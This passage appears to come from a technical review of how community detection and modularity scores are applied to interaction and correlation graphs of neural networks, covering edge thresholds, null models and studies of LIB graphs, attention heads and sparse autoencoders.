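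Results were best near the percolation threshold, the highest threshold that leaves the graph's largest connected component intact. Bordier and colleagues recommend it because it adapts to each graph. If every graph were given the same density instead, the graphs of patients with weak connections would include more spurious edges than those of healthy people, and the patients' brains would look more random than they are. The same could happen in a comparison between an untrained neural network and a trained one.

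They also applied Louvain to a graph of 638 brain regions from 27 volunteers. Below the percolation threshold, the areas for movement, touch, hearing and vision formed one large community. At the threshold, this community split into a sensorimotor community and a visual one. Above the threshold, some of the sensorimotor regions joined temporal regions in a new community. Raising the threshold can therefore regroup nodes as well as split communities, and the communities found at two thresholds can be broadly similar but still differ in a particular group.

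The simulations apply only partly to neural networks. Researchers can run a network on far more data than a brain scan provides, which brings them closer to the noise-free case, where weak edges did no harm. But many weak edges in an interaction graph are real and make no difference to the output, and researchers can identify these only by testing the network itself.

### Letting performance set the cutoff

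One could keep only the edges that the network needs. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for image-generating diffusion models, partly does this. It ranks each edge by how much its source contributes to its target, multiplied by how much the target contributes to the output, so a strong edge into a node with no effect on the output ranks low. Pruning removes about 90% of the edges and raises the attribution error by about 4 percentage points, but the user still has to choose the thresholds.

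Bushnaq and colleagues derive the threshold for LIB graphs from the network's performance. For the edges between two adjacent layers, the search works as follows:

1. Sort the edges by strength.
2. Remove a number of them, starting with the weakest, and measure the network's accuracy or loss.
3. If the result still meets a chosen target, remove more. If it doesn't, put some back.
4. Halve the range of possible numbers each time, until only the smallest number of edges that meets the target is left.
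5. Take the strength of the weakest remaining edge as the cutoff.

This is a bisection search, so it needs about 12 trials for 3,600 edges and about 20 for the nearly 590,000 edges between two sets of 768 features. These counts are consistent with the 10 to 20 trials that Bushnaq and colleagues report.

Each trial must remove an edge without removing the node it comes from. Suppose a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The intact outputs are 3 and 1. To ablate the edge from x₂ to y₁, one first runs the layer with x₂ set to zero, which gives 2 and 2, and keeps only y₁ = 2. A second run with x₂ intact supplies y₂ = 1. The rest of the network then continues from the combined values, 2 and 1. (LIB features are centred, so setting one to zero sets it to its average.)

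Removing many edges at once requires running the layer separately for each output node that loses a different set of inputs, so a layer with 768 output features may need 768 runs in every trial. Combining the outputs of these runs can also produce activations that no input could produce. For example, if y₁ and y₂ were both copies of x₁, ablating the edge from x₁ to y₁ would make them differ. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say the technique seems to work in practice.

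Researchers still have to choose the performance target. For a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, the target was 99.9% accuracy. For image classifiers, it was accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, and 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to meet it. For language models, the loss could rise by 0.1, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a relatively large and arbitrary allowance, and with it they could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in GPT-2 small. They searched one layer at a time, so removing the surplus edges from every layer at once might reduce performance by more than the target allows.

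The search also assumes that stronger edges matter more, but edge strength measures only the effect on the next layer, which may not change the output. LIB reduces this problem by scaling each feature according to how strongly the next layer responds to it, though that response may still have no effect on later layers. A weak edge that does matter causes a different problem, because it lowers the cutoff. Suppose a layer has 1,000 edges, only 50 of them matter, and the weakest of the 50 ranks 900th in strength. The search cannot remove that edge, so it also keeps the 899 stronger ones, 850 of which don't matter.

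Bisection also works properly only if removing more edges always makes the network worse. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that ablating some parts of a network trained on modular addition improves its loss. If removing edges first pushes performance below the target and removing more then restores it, the search may never try the smaller set of edges.

Which edges are kept also depends on how the pruning method treats the parts it removes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides a model's weights into small components, prunes its graphs using two tests. The simpler test requires only that the kept components reproduce a prediction. The stricter test also requires the prediction to survive adversarial sampling, which searches for settings of the discarded components that would spoil it. Graphs from the simpler test often look interpretable and have far fewer components,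 but the paper presents them as a warning and bases its main analysis on the stricter test. LIB's search sets discarded interactions to a single fixed value, so it resembles the simpler test and may remove edges that the stricter one would keep.

### The argument for logarithms

After the search, Bushnaq and colleagues replace each edge strength with log(strength/ε), where ε is the cutoff, and pass the result to the Leiden algorithm. With base-10 logarithms, an edge at the cutoff gets a weight of 0, one ten times as strong gets 1, and one a thousand times as strong gets 3. The choice of base doesn't affect Q.

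Bushnaq and colleagues explain the reason for the logarithm in their paper on degeneracy, which draws on singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. They measure changes in a network by its behavioural loss, the average squared difference between its outputs and those of the original network on the training data. A free direction is a way of changing the parameters that keeps this loss at zero, such as the rescaling of a ReLU neuron described earlier.

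Two directions can each be free on their own but not together. For example, if the loss is w₁²w₂² and both parameters are zero, either can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The region of zero loss is a cross instead of a plane, so the network has one degree of freedom instead of two. If two modules have no effect on each other, a free direction in one stays free however the other changes, so their degrees of freedom add up.

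According to the theory, training favours solutions with more freedom because they occupy more of the low-loss parameter space. Separate modules keep all of their freedom, so Bushnaq and colleagues expect training to favour modular networks, all else being equal.

Suppose module M₁ passes some values to module M₂. Bushnaq and colleagues call these values mediating variables. A parameter change inside M₁ that was previously free may alter one of them and so affect M₂. Only changes that leave every mediating variable unchanged are certain not to interfere with the free directions of M₂. Each mediating variable therefore adds a constraint that reduces M₁'s freedom.

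A weak connection constrains M₁ less. If a mediating variable affects M₂ through a connection of strength w, changing the variable by δ raises the loss by roughly w²δ². With a loss cutoff of ε, meaning that smaller increases don't count, δ can be as large as √ε/w. Take ε = 0.0001, so √ε = 0.01:

- With a connection of 1, the variable can move by 0.01. Compared with a range of 1, this shrinks the available region by a factor of 100.
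- With a connection of 0.1, it can move by 0.1, which shrinks the region by a factor of 10.
- With a connection of 0.01, it can move by 1, so there is effectively no constraint.

Two independent connections of 0.1 shrink the region by 10 × 10 = 100, as much as one connection of 1. Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add. Bushnaq and colleagues give a connection of strength w the weight

1 − 2 log w / log ε

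which is 1 for w = 1, ½ for w = 0.1 and 0 for w = 0.01. They treat anything weaker than √ε as no connection. The weight is proportional to log(w/√ε), so the cutoff for strengths is √ε, not ε. In the LIB paper, ε stands for the weakest edge kept and takes the place of √ε here.

The derivation assumes that the constraints are independent and that each would remove the same number of degrees of freedom if its connection had a strength of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues say that real constraints are rarely completely independent, and they offer the formula as a rough starting guess. They also hold the parameters between the modules fixed, so the argument doesn't cover free directions that could open up if those parameters changed. These might interfere with the free directions inside the modules.

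For this reason, they do not conclude that more modular networks reliably have more freedom. There may be far more non-modular solutions in practice, and the one with the lowest loss and the most freedom may be among them. They know of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have such an advantage, but they have not proved that there isn't one.

The choice of the loss cutoff is, in their words, "still an open problem". They suggest basing it on the question being studied, for example on how much networks trained from different random seeds vary. The choice affects how much weak connections count relative to strong ones. If ε is 0.00000001 instead of 0.0001, a connection of 0.1 has a weight of ¾, so two of them outweigh one connection of 1.

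### From the argument to a score

Even if the argument is right, it supports finding modules by minimising the sum of the logarithms of the edge weights between them, which is not the procedure used on LIB graphs. That sum is zero if the whole network is one module, so the procedure needs another criterion for dividing the network. Maximising Q provides one through its null model, but the argument doesn't justify that null model. Q also depends on the edges inside modules, and the argument gives no reason to take logarithms of their weights.

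The argument also counts mediating variables rather than edges. Suppose a node in one module has ten edges of strength 0.1 to nodes in another. This node is a single mediating variable, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that one could add up its connections, which gives a strength of 1 and, with ε = 0.0001, a weight of 1. Taking the logarithm of each edge separately gives a total weight of 10 × ½ = 5. Logarithms therefore don't solve the problem of a single node with many outgoing edges, which was part of the reason for wanting node-connectivity.

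The two triangles show how much the cutoff affects the score. Let the edges inside the triangles have a strength of 1 and the edge between them, the bridge, a strength of 0.1. The division into two triangles then scores as follows:

| Edge weights | Inside | Bridge | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw strengths | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| log(strength/0.1) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| log(strength/0.01) | 2 | 1 | 0.42 |
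| log(strength/0.001) | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| log(strength/0.000001) | 6 | 5 | 0.38 |
| All edges equal | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |

As the cutoff falls, the logarithms become more alike and Q approaches the value for a graph with unweighted edges. A stricter performance target lowers the cutoff to keep weaker edges, so it would lower Q here even though the network is the same. The percolation threshold of this graph is 0.1, since removing the bridge disconnects the triangles. Using 0.1 as the cutoff would give the bridge a weight of 0 and remove the connection the threshold was supposed to preserve.

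The cutoff can also change which communities score best. For example, a node might have one edge of weight 1 to group A and three edges of weight 0.1 to group B, where the two groups have about the same total degree. With raw strengths, the node belongs with A, because 1 is more than 0.3. With logarithms and a cutoff of 0.01, its edge to A has weight 2 and its edges to B total 3, so it moves to B. With a cutoff of 0.05, the totals are 1.3 and 0.9, so it moves back to A. A single misranked edge elsewhere in the layer could lower the cutoff enough to cause such a move.

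### How stable the kept edges are

Studies of attribution graphs have measured how much the set of kept edges varies. These graphs describe single prompts or tasks, but researchers prune them in similar ways. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each graph with one threshold for nodes and one for edges. Each threshold keeps the most influential items until they account for a set share of the total influence. Parekh tried nine combinations of thresholds on 50 short factual prompts for the language model Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

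On average, two combinations of node and edge thresholds shared only 33% of the edges that either kept in Gemma, and 35% in Llama. This disagreement is partly deliberate, because Parekh paired strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and loose node thresholds with strict edge thresholds, so that no graph would simply contain another. Still, a researcher might plausibly choose any of these settings.

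The strongest edges were much more stable. The edges that all nine combinations kept made up 81% of the total edge strength of the full graph in Gemma and 89% in Llama, although they were about a fortieth of the edges that at least one combination kept. They also connect nodes that affect the model's output. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of these nodes with their values from a prompt with a different answer. The output score shifted towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that at least one combination kept.

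How much the unstable edges affect community detection depends on how one scales the edge strengths. With raw strengths, they contribute little to Q because most of the total strength is in the stable core. Taking logarithms gives them much more weight, because an edge at 1,000 times the cutoff then counts only three times as much as one at 10 times the cutoff, and there are usually far more of the weaker edges.

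A new sample of data can also change which edges are selected. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates this source of variation from sensitivity to the researcher's settings, and measures both by the overlap between sets of edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 for each task and selected the most important edges in each sample. The edges varied considerably with a common method based on integrated gradients, and less with a modified method that explained the model's behaviour about equally well. Part of the instability therefore came from how the original method measured edges.

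However, edge selection is more consistent than chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) selected edges from the 32,491 in a graph of GPT-2 small, varying the threshold on the number of edges and other choices, such as the ablation method and the wording of the prompts. For a fixed number of edges, the selected sets had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random sets of the same size. The study covers one model and one task.

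A TopK sparse autoencoder selects features before anyone prunes an edge, keeping only the k with the highest scores. Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 5, 3.1 and 3.0. If zeroing a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation drops from 3.1 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 3.0. A standard attribution graph uses derivatives and keeps the original selection, so it predicts only the 0.2 decrease.

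In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK autoencoders. Each pair covers two successive layers of a small Pythia language model, and the autoencoders keep 16 or 32 of 32,768 features at each token position. At 512 positions, Li zeroed each selected feature of the earlier layer, one at a time, and recorded which features the later autoencoder then selected.

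Zeroing a single feature changed the later layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair, and reducing it by a tenth did so in 19% to 25%. When zeroing changed the selection, the features that entered or left accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the later layer's features. Li scored predictions of the change in these features by their error relative to the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. The standard graph's median error was between 0.74 and 0.80. Li's "margin graph" reduced the error to between 0.03 and 0.13 by adding the predicted change to every feature's score and then selecting the top k again.

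The selection rule causes most of this instability. Li also tested a pair of autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, so a newly selected feature starts near zero instead of jumping to a larger value. For that pair, the standard graph's error was only 0.075, and features that crossed zero accounted for 5% of the change.

Predicting the features better did not make the model's output easier to predict. In one pair, Li inserted the predicted features into the model and measured how strongly it preferred the verb form that agreed with the subject. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The entering and leaving features change the activations more than the model itself does, and a change in what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct cancels the excess. At least on this task, much of the turnover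 among nodes seems to reflect the autoencoder's cutoff rather than the model's computation.

The margin graph also does less well when many features change together, as they would if a community were ablated. When Li zeroed all 16 selected features of one pair at once, the margin graph's error was 0.67 and the standard graph's was 0.63. For these cases Li recommends integrated gradients followed by a new selection, which had an error of at most 0.124.

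Li did not vary the threshold on edge strength, but did measure how much a graph depends on features just below the cutoff for nodes. Li trained autoencoders on the same model from six random seeds, each keeping 32 features per position, and rewrote the features of one as combinations of the features of another. When the second autoencoder could use all its features, the rewritten graph reproduced 85% of the first one's squared edge strength. With only its selected features, it reproduced 47%. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random 10%. Many edges are missing from one graph and present in another only because a feature ranked slightly below 32nd.

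## Comparing the score with chance and with untrained networks

A high Q alone is weak evidence of communities, because the algorithm searches a huge number of divisions and returns the best one it finds. Chance concentrations of edges can produce a positive score. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation on a randomised version of the graph or the network. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they randomise.

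### Random graphs with high scores

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed in 2004 that graphs with purely random edges can have a high Q. One of their examples has 200 nodes, and each pair has an edge with probability 0.02. The graph then has about 400 edges, and a node has 4 on average. Seven equal groups chosen at random would each contain about 8 edges. But there are so many ways to choose seven groups that at least one of them typically has about 36 edges inside each group. Its score is

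Q = 7 × 36/400 − 1/7 ≈ 0.49

which is in the middle of the range that Newman and Girvan reported for networks with strong communities.

Regular graphs can score even higher. If 100 nodes form a ring and each connects only to its two neighbours, cutting the ring into ten arcs of ten nodes leaves 90 of the 100 edges inside the arcs. The score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although every place on the ring is equally good to cut.

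For random graphs, the score depends mainly on d, the average number of edges per node. McDiarmid and Skerman (2018), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, proved that when d is at least 1, the highest Q shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, unless nearly every pair of nodes has an edge. Their proof corrected Guimerà and colleagues, who had estimated a faster decline, and confirmed the rate that the physicists Reichardt and Bornholdt had predicted. Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula is 0.97 × √((1 − p)/d), where p is the probability of an edge between two nodes. With d = 4 it gives 0.48, close to the example above. When d is below 1, a large random graph splits into many small pieces, and Q approaches 1.

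Pruning an interaction graph therefore raises the score that chance alone would produce. Suppose a graph of 600 nodes has random edges between 10% of all pairs. The formula gives a Q of about 0.12. If a researcher keeps only a tenth of these edges, chosen without regard to groups, Q rises to about 0.39. McDiarmid and Skerman propose, as a minimum requirement, that a division counts as significant only if it scores higher than a random graph with the same edge density.

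### Why rewiring fails for correlations

A stricter comparison uses the configuration model. Graphs are sampled from it by repeatedly picking two edges, A–B and C–D, and replacing them with A–D and C–B. According to *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020), the configuration model is still the default null model for Q in brain research, despite its limitations.

Correlations could not produce most of these rewired graphs, because rewiring ignores the tendency of two variables that correlate with a third to correlate with each other. Masuda and colleagues point out that even independent random numbers give correlation graphs with many triangles, whereas rewired graphs have few. Comparing the two would therefore show significant clustering in random data.

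The same error can occur when the activity is real but the connections are random. *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (2012) simulated randomly connected systems and found that their correlation graphs still looked like small-world networks, which combine many triangles with short paths between nodes. The size of the bias depended on the density and strengths of the connections. Brain researchers usually don't know these, but anyone studying an artificial network can look them up.

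MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, traced the problem to the null term of Q. In a correlation matrix, a node's weighted degree is the sum of its correlations. If every node's activity has mean 0 and variance 1, this sum equals the covariance between the node's activity and the total activity of all nodes. The null term kᵢkⱼ/2m then becomes

expected correlation of i and j = r(i, total) × r(j, total)

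where r(i, total) is the correlation between node i and the total. For independent nodes, the expected correlation should be zero. Here it is high for any two nodes that follow the total, and a large community follows the total because it makes up much of it.

In one of their examples, 1,000 nodes form eight communities with between 4 and 502 members. The correlation is 1 between nodes in the same community and 0 between nodes in different ones. The null term predicts 0.75 within the largest community and 0.37 between the two largest. The largest community is therefore the hardest to detect, and raising γ makes this worse. Above about 1.33, the predicted correlation within the largest community exceeds 1, which is impossible, and maximising Q splits the community even though all its members behave identically.

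MacMahon and Garlaschelli replace the null term with the correlations that noise would produce. They use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure the variance along each principal component. For N independent nodes and an unlimited number of inputs, all eigenvalues would be 1. With T inputs, they spread out between (1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))², if N and T are large and T is larger than N. The new null term contains the part of the matrix that comes from components with eigenvalues at or below the upper limit.

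The null model can also include the component with the largest eigenvalue, if all nodes rise and fall together along it. For the daily returns of 445 stocks over 2,500 days, noise should produce eigenvalues of up to about 2, but the largest was about 175 and represented the movement of the whole market. If such a component isn't subtracted, putting all nodes in a single community can give the highest score. Subtracting it leaves the correlations specific to groups of stocks.

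For 144 attention heads and 100,000 independent tokens, the limits would be 0.93 and 1.08, so sampling noise would hardly matter. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, which widens the range. The common component probably matters more in transformers, since the heads of a layer share an input.

The choice of null model can determine which groups researchers find. Masuda and colleagues describe a study of cells in the biological clock of mice, which share a strong rhythm. Neither thresholding the correlations nor maximising the ordinary Q separated the cells into meaningful groups. Maximising a version of Q with noise and the shared rhythm in its null term separated them into an inner and an outer population that were negatively correlated with each other. Scores from this version are usually much lower than ordinary Q scores, and MacMahon and Garlaschelli warn against interpreting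 them on an absolute scale.

### What each comparison tests

Studies of neural networks use several other comparisons besides rewiring:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewired edges | each node's number of edges | which nodes share an edge | whether the graph is more modular than its degrees imply |
| Time-shuffled activity | each node's own activity | how the nodes' activities line up | whether the nodes correlate at all |
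| Permuted labels | the communities and the number of nodes with each label | which node has which label | whether the communities match known roles |
| Random groups of equal size | the network and the size of the group | which nodes belong to the group | whether a chosen group is unusual |
| Random weights | the architecture, the dataset and the analysis | what the network has learned | whether training produced the structure |

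Swapping edges preserves the number of edges at each node but not the weighted degree, which is the total strength of those edges, unless all edges have the same strength. If A–B has a strength of 0.9 and C–D has 0.1, swapping them changes the weighted degree of at least two of the four nodes. A graph in which every pair of nodes has an edge allows no swaps.

One way to shuffle activity over time is to put each node's values in random order, which preserves only how often each value occurs. This makes chance correlations too small if activity changes slowly from token to token, because two slow signals can easily drift in the same direction for a while. Masuda and colleagues describe two remedies. Phase randomisation splits each signal into waves of different frequencies and shifts them at random, which preserves the strength of every frequency. The other joins the ends of each signal into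 a ring and rotates each ring by a random amount, so each node keeps its whole sequence of values.

A score higher than that of time-shuffled activations is only weak evidence of groups. It shows that the nodes are not independent, but any shared input also makes nodes correlate, whether or not they form groups.

The random-weight comparison is more demanding because the untrained network has the same shared inputs. But new random weights differ from trained ones in size, which can affect the activations. Filan and colleagues avoided that difference in their weight graphs by shuffling the trained weights within each layer. Neither version of the comparison tests whether the structure produced by training consists of modules.

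### A graph of attention heads

*Transformer Connectomics* reports two of these comparisons for language models, one with permuted labels and one with random weights. Li and colleagues borrowed their methods from brain research. They treated attention heads like brain regions and ordinary text like a resting-state scan, which records a person's brain activity while they do no particular task. They applied the Louvain algorithm to the graph of correlations between heads described earlier, which was corrected for the norm of the residual stream and had no negative edges.

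Li and colleagues tested whether the communities in Llama-3.1-8B reflect a known feature of its architecture. The model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads. Each head computes its own queries, but sets of four heads share the same keys and values. They ran about 50,000 tokens through the model and compared heads in the same layer. The average size of the correlation was 0.360 for heads in the same set and 0.176 for heads in different sets.

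They then measured purity, which is the share of a set's heads that are in the same community as most of the set. A set with three of its four heads in one community has a purity of 75%. The average over all sets was 79.5%. When they shuffled heads between sets within each layer, the average was 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

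Purity is high by chance because the sets are small and the communities are large. If a layer's heads are split evenly between two communities, four heads picked at random are all in the same community about 10% of the time, split three to one about 50% of the time, and two to two about 40%. Their average purity is about 67%, almost the same as the shuffled value in Llama. The measured purity is only about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

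Whatever its size, the effect is weak evidence about what the model has learned, because heads that share keys and values might have similar activity even before training. Li and colleagues report a random-weight control only for GPT-2 small.

### Matching communities to a known circuit

In GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues compared the communities with a circuit that other researchers had found through experiments on the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes how this circuit completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with "Anna". Duplicate token heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this to keep the name mover heads from attending to "Tom", and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Negative name mover heads make "Anna" less likely, and backup name mover heads take over if the name mover heads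 are ablated. The circuit also includes previous token heads and induction heads, which provide another way to detect the repeated name. In total, it has 26 heads in seven roles.

Besides purity, Li and colleagues used normalised mutual information (NMI), computed only on these 26 heads:

NMI = 2I(C;Y) / (H(C) + H(Y))

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the roles, meaning how uncertain one is about the role of a randomly chosen head, and H(C) is the entropy of the communities. The mutual information I(C;Y) is the amount by which knowing a head's community reduces the uncertainty about its role. An example with two heads in role A and two in role B shows how the measures differ:

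| Communities | Purity | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| {A, A} and {B, B} | 1 | 1 |
| {A, A, B, B} | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} and {A, B} | 0.5 | 0 |
| {A}, {A}, {B} and {B} | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Purity doesn't penalise putting different roles together, so one community containing every head gets a perfect score. NMI penalises this but is lenient when the heads are divided too finely. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) shows that this bias can change which clustering algorithm seems best. The paper also explains that random labels score above zero because mutual information cannot be negative, so chance matches raise the average and no negative scores offset them. This effect is largest for small samples, and here each role has fewer than four heads on average.

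The results were as follows, with and without the correction for the residual stream:

| | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, corrected | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Trained, uncorrected | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Trained, permuted labels | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In the trained model, 21 or 22 of the 26 heads were in the main community for their role, compared with about 17 with permuted labels. About 3 in 10,000 permutations matched the uncorrected NMI, and about 2 in 1,000 matched the corrected one, so the communities contain some information about the roles. If we rescale NMI so that permuted labels score 0 and a perfect match scores 1, the trained model scores between 0.24 and 0.29.

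Comparing the trained model's NMI with the random-weight value of 0.05 makes the result look stronger than it is. The NMI expected by chance depends on the number and sizes of the communities, which can differ between the two models. For the trained model's communities, it is 0.17. The untrained model's low NMI and fairly high purity would be consistent with a division that puts most of the labelled heads in one community.

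Permuting the labels also removes any link between role and layer. A head can directly affect only heads in later layers, so S-inhibition heads must come before the name movers they influence. Li and colleagues found strong correlations within layers, so the communities may partly follow depth. Communities that only separated early heads from late ones would still match the real roles better than permuted ones. Permuting labels only between heads in the same or neighbouring layers would test whether depth explains the match, as would scoring a simple division by layer.

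A few communities are enough to reach these scores. If the seven roles were equally common, and one community contained all the heads of three roles while another contained the rest, NMI would be about 0.52, even though each community would mix several roles.

### The choice of γ

Li and colleagues tried 16 values of the resolution parameter γ between 0.5 and 2 and say they kept the division with the largest Q(γ). They chose this rule so that the known circuit labels could not influence which division they kept. But scores at different values of γ are not comparable.

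*Post-Processing Partitions to Identify Domains of Modularity Optimization* (Weir, Emmons and colleagues, 2017) explains that, for a fixed division, Q(γ) is a straight line that falls as γ rises. The best division at any γ scores at least as high at every lower γ, so the maximum Q can only fall too. For the two triangles joined by one edge, the maximum falls from 0.61 at γ = 0.5 to 0.36 at γ = 1 and −0.14 at γ = 2, although the same division is best at all three values.

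The rule therefore selects the lowest γ tried, unless the Louvain algorithm misses a better division at that value. Low values of γ favour few, large communities, which make purity high by chance.

However, the reported scores do not fit the stated rule. Li and colleagues report a Q of 0.176 for trained GPT-2 small and 0.008 for the version with random weights. At γ = 0.5, a single community containing all heads scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the best division must score at least that much. The reported values look like scores at γ = 1. If the software also selected the division by its score at γ = 1, it would not have favoured the lowest γ. The paper doesn't make clear whether it did.

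Weir and colleagues describe two better ways to choose γ. The first, from earlier work, compares Q at each γ with the scores of random graphs at the same γ and picks a value where the difference is large. The second, which is their own, collects the divisions found at all values of γ and calculates the range of γ over which each one scores best. A wide range suggests that the division doesn't depend on a precise choice of γ.

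The gap between 0.176 and 0.008 is good evidence that training changed the graph, but weaker evidence that the graph has separate communities. Li and colleagues describe tests with rewired edges and phase-randomised activity but report no results from them. They also did no ablations, so they do not know whether any of the communities has its own function. They present the communities as hypotheses for later experiments.

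### Neurons for rare tokens

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, started with a set of neurons that seemed to share a function and tested whether they formed communities. Liu replaced the activation of each neuron in the last MLP layer with its mean and measured how much the model's loss changed. For common tokens, a neuron's influence fell steadily with its rank. For rare tokens, the 15 to 20 most influential neurons, which Liu calls plateau neurons, had clearly more influence than this trend would predict.

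To look for communities, Liu correlated the plateau neurons' activations over 1,000 contexts, dropped correlations between −0.1 and 0.1, and ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times. The score was a signed version of Q, and the comparison was with 100 random groups of equal size:

| Model | Excitatory plateau neurons | Inhibitory plateau neurons | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
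| GPT-2 XL | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

None of the differences was significant, and spectral clustering gave a similar result. Liu concludes that the plateau neurons are distributed across the layer and do not form modules.

The test is poorly suited to that conclusion because each graph contains only the neurons of one group, so Q measures whether the group splits into smaller communities. If all the plateau neurons worked together as one module, their graph would have no good division and Q would be close to 0. For example, 16 neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.9 have a maximum Q of exactly 0. A low score could therefore mean that the neurons form a single module or that they form none. A better test would divide the graph of the whole layer into communities and count how many plateau neurons end up in the same one, compared with randomly chosen neurons.

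The groups are also very small, because Liu divided the 15 to 20 neurons into excitatory and inhibitory ones. The scores had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

Liu also tested whether the plateau neurons depend on input from particular attention heads. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the most important head reduced the neurons' activation by 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a random head and 45.3% for all heads in a layer. This is better evidence of distributed processing because it measures the effect of an intervention. But removing one head at a time can miss a group of heads that can replace each other.

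Even a better test on neurons could miss modules made of directions. Saha and colleagues trained a method to find one set of directions for sentence structure and another for meaning in language models. The two sets separated even though they involved the same neurons. Liu's graphs could not show this kind of separation because their nodes are neurons.

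## Communities found in local interaction basis graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues designed the local interaction basis (LIB) partly to make modules easier to find. In 2024 they built LIB graphs for two language models and two small networks, one that adds numbers and one that classifies images. They searched these graphs for modules with the Leiden algorithm and by eye. No other study has tested so directly whether a graph of interacting features splits into modules.

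### Modular addition

The first network is a single-layer transformer that takes two numbers, x and y, between 0 and 112, and outputs the remainder of x + y after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five such networks from different random seeds on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and all five learned to answer the remaining pairs correctly.

The task makes a good test because earlier research had worked out how transformers tend to solve it. They add with waves:

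1. The network represents each input by waves of a few frequencies. For frequency k, these are cos(2πkx/113) and sin(2πkx/113), and the same for y.
2. It multiplies waves of x by waves of y. Since cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, the products combine into waves that depend only on x + y.
3. It gives each possible answer a the score cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when a is correct.

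A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could push it above the correct one. With several frequencies, a wrong answer that scores high on one usually scores lower on another. If the network uses frequencies 49, 38 and 36 equally, the best wrong answer has an average score of only 0.83.

Multiplying waves of two different frequencies produces terms that don't help with addition, so interactions between frequencies should be of little use. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore hoped to find one community for each frequency. They could check because they had labelled every LIB feature with the waves that explain its variance. Some labels are ambiguous, since features late in the network can mix frequencies without harm. Among the ten most important features in each of three layers, a single wave explained more than 90% of the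 variance for 13 to 18 of the 30, depending on the network. Principal components did about as well in four of the five networks.

In the graph that Bushnaq and colleagues present as their main example, the communities mostly separate frequencies 49, 38 and 36, the most important in that network. They state that they cherry-picked this network as the simplest of the five, and that they lowered the resolution parameter γ from its default of 1 to 0.5. The other networks had less clear-cut communities. They conclude that the algorithm "does not achieve our goals reliably".

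Choosing the network and choosing γ both weaken the evidence. If clustering had a 20% chance of producing a neat match by luck in each network, the best of five would look neat 67% of the time. Adjusting γ until the communities fit also uses the frequency labels, which exist only because researchers already understood the algorithm. Nobody has such labels for a whole language model, so γ could not be chosen this way there. The paper also gives no measure of how well communities and frequencies match, no comparison with shuffled labels, and no value of Q for any network.

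The example shows that clustering a LIB graph can recover a known structure in at least one case. Bushnaq and colleagues, in their paper on degeneracy, describe the toy models' representations as "sparse, modular and interpretable", but one network out of five is too little evidence for that description.

They also never ablated a whole community to see what it does, although they removed features and edges to see how many the network needed. In this network, the prediction would be unusually precise. Removing the community for frequency 49 should remove that wave from the scores and leave the other two. Accuracy would be the wrong measure, because if the remaining waves, of frequencies 38 and 36, had equal amplitude, the correct answer would still score highest, but its lead over the runner-up would shrink from 0.17 to 0.02.

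### Animals and vehicles

The image classifiers are five small MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each. Bushnaq and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Six classes are animals and four are vehicles, although the paper counts five of each. The networks reached about 47% accuracy, compared with 41% for logistic regression, a linear method.

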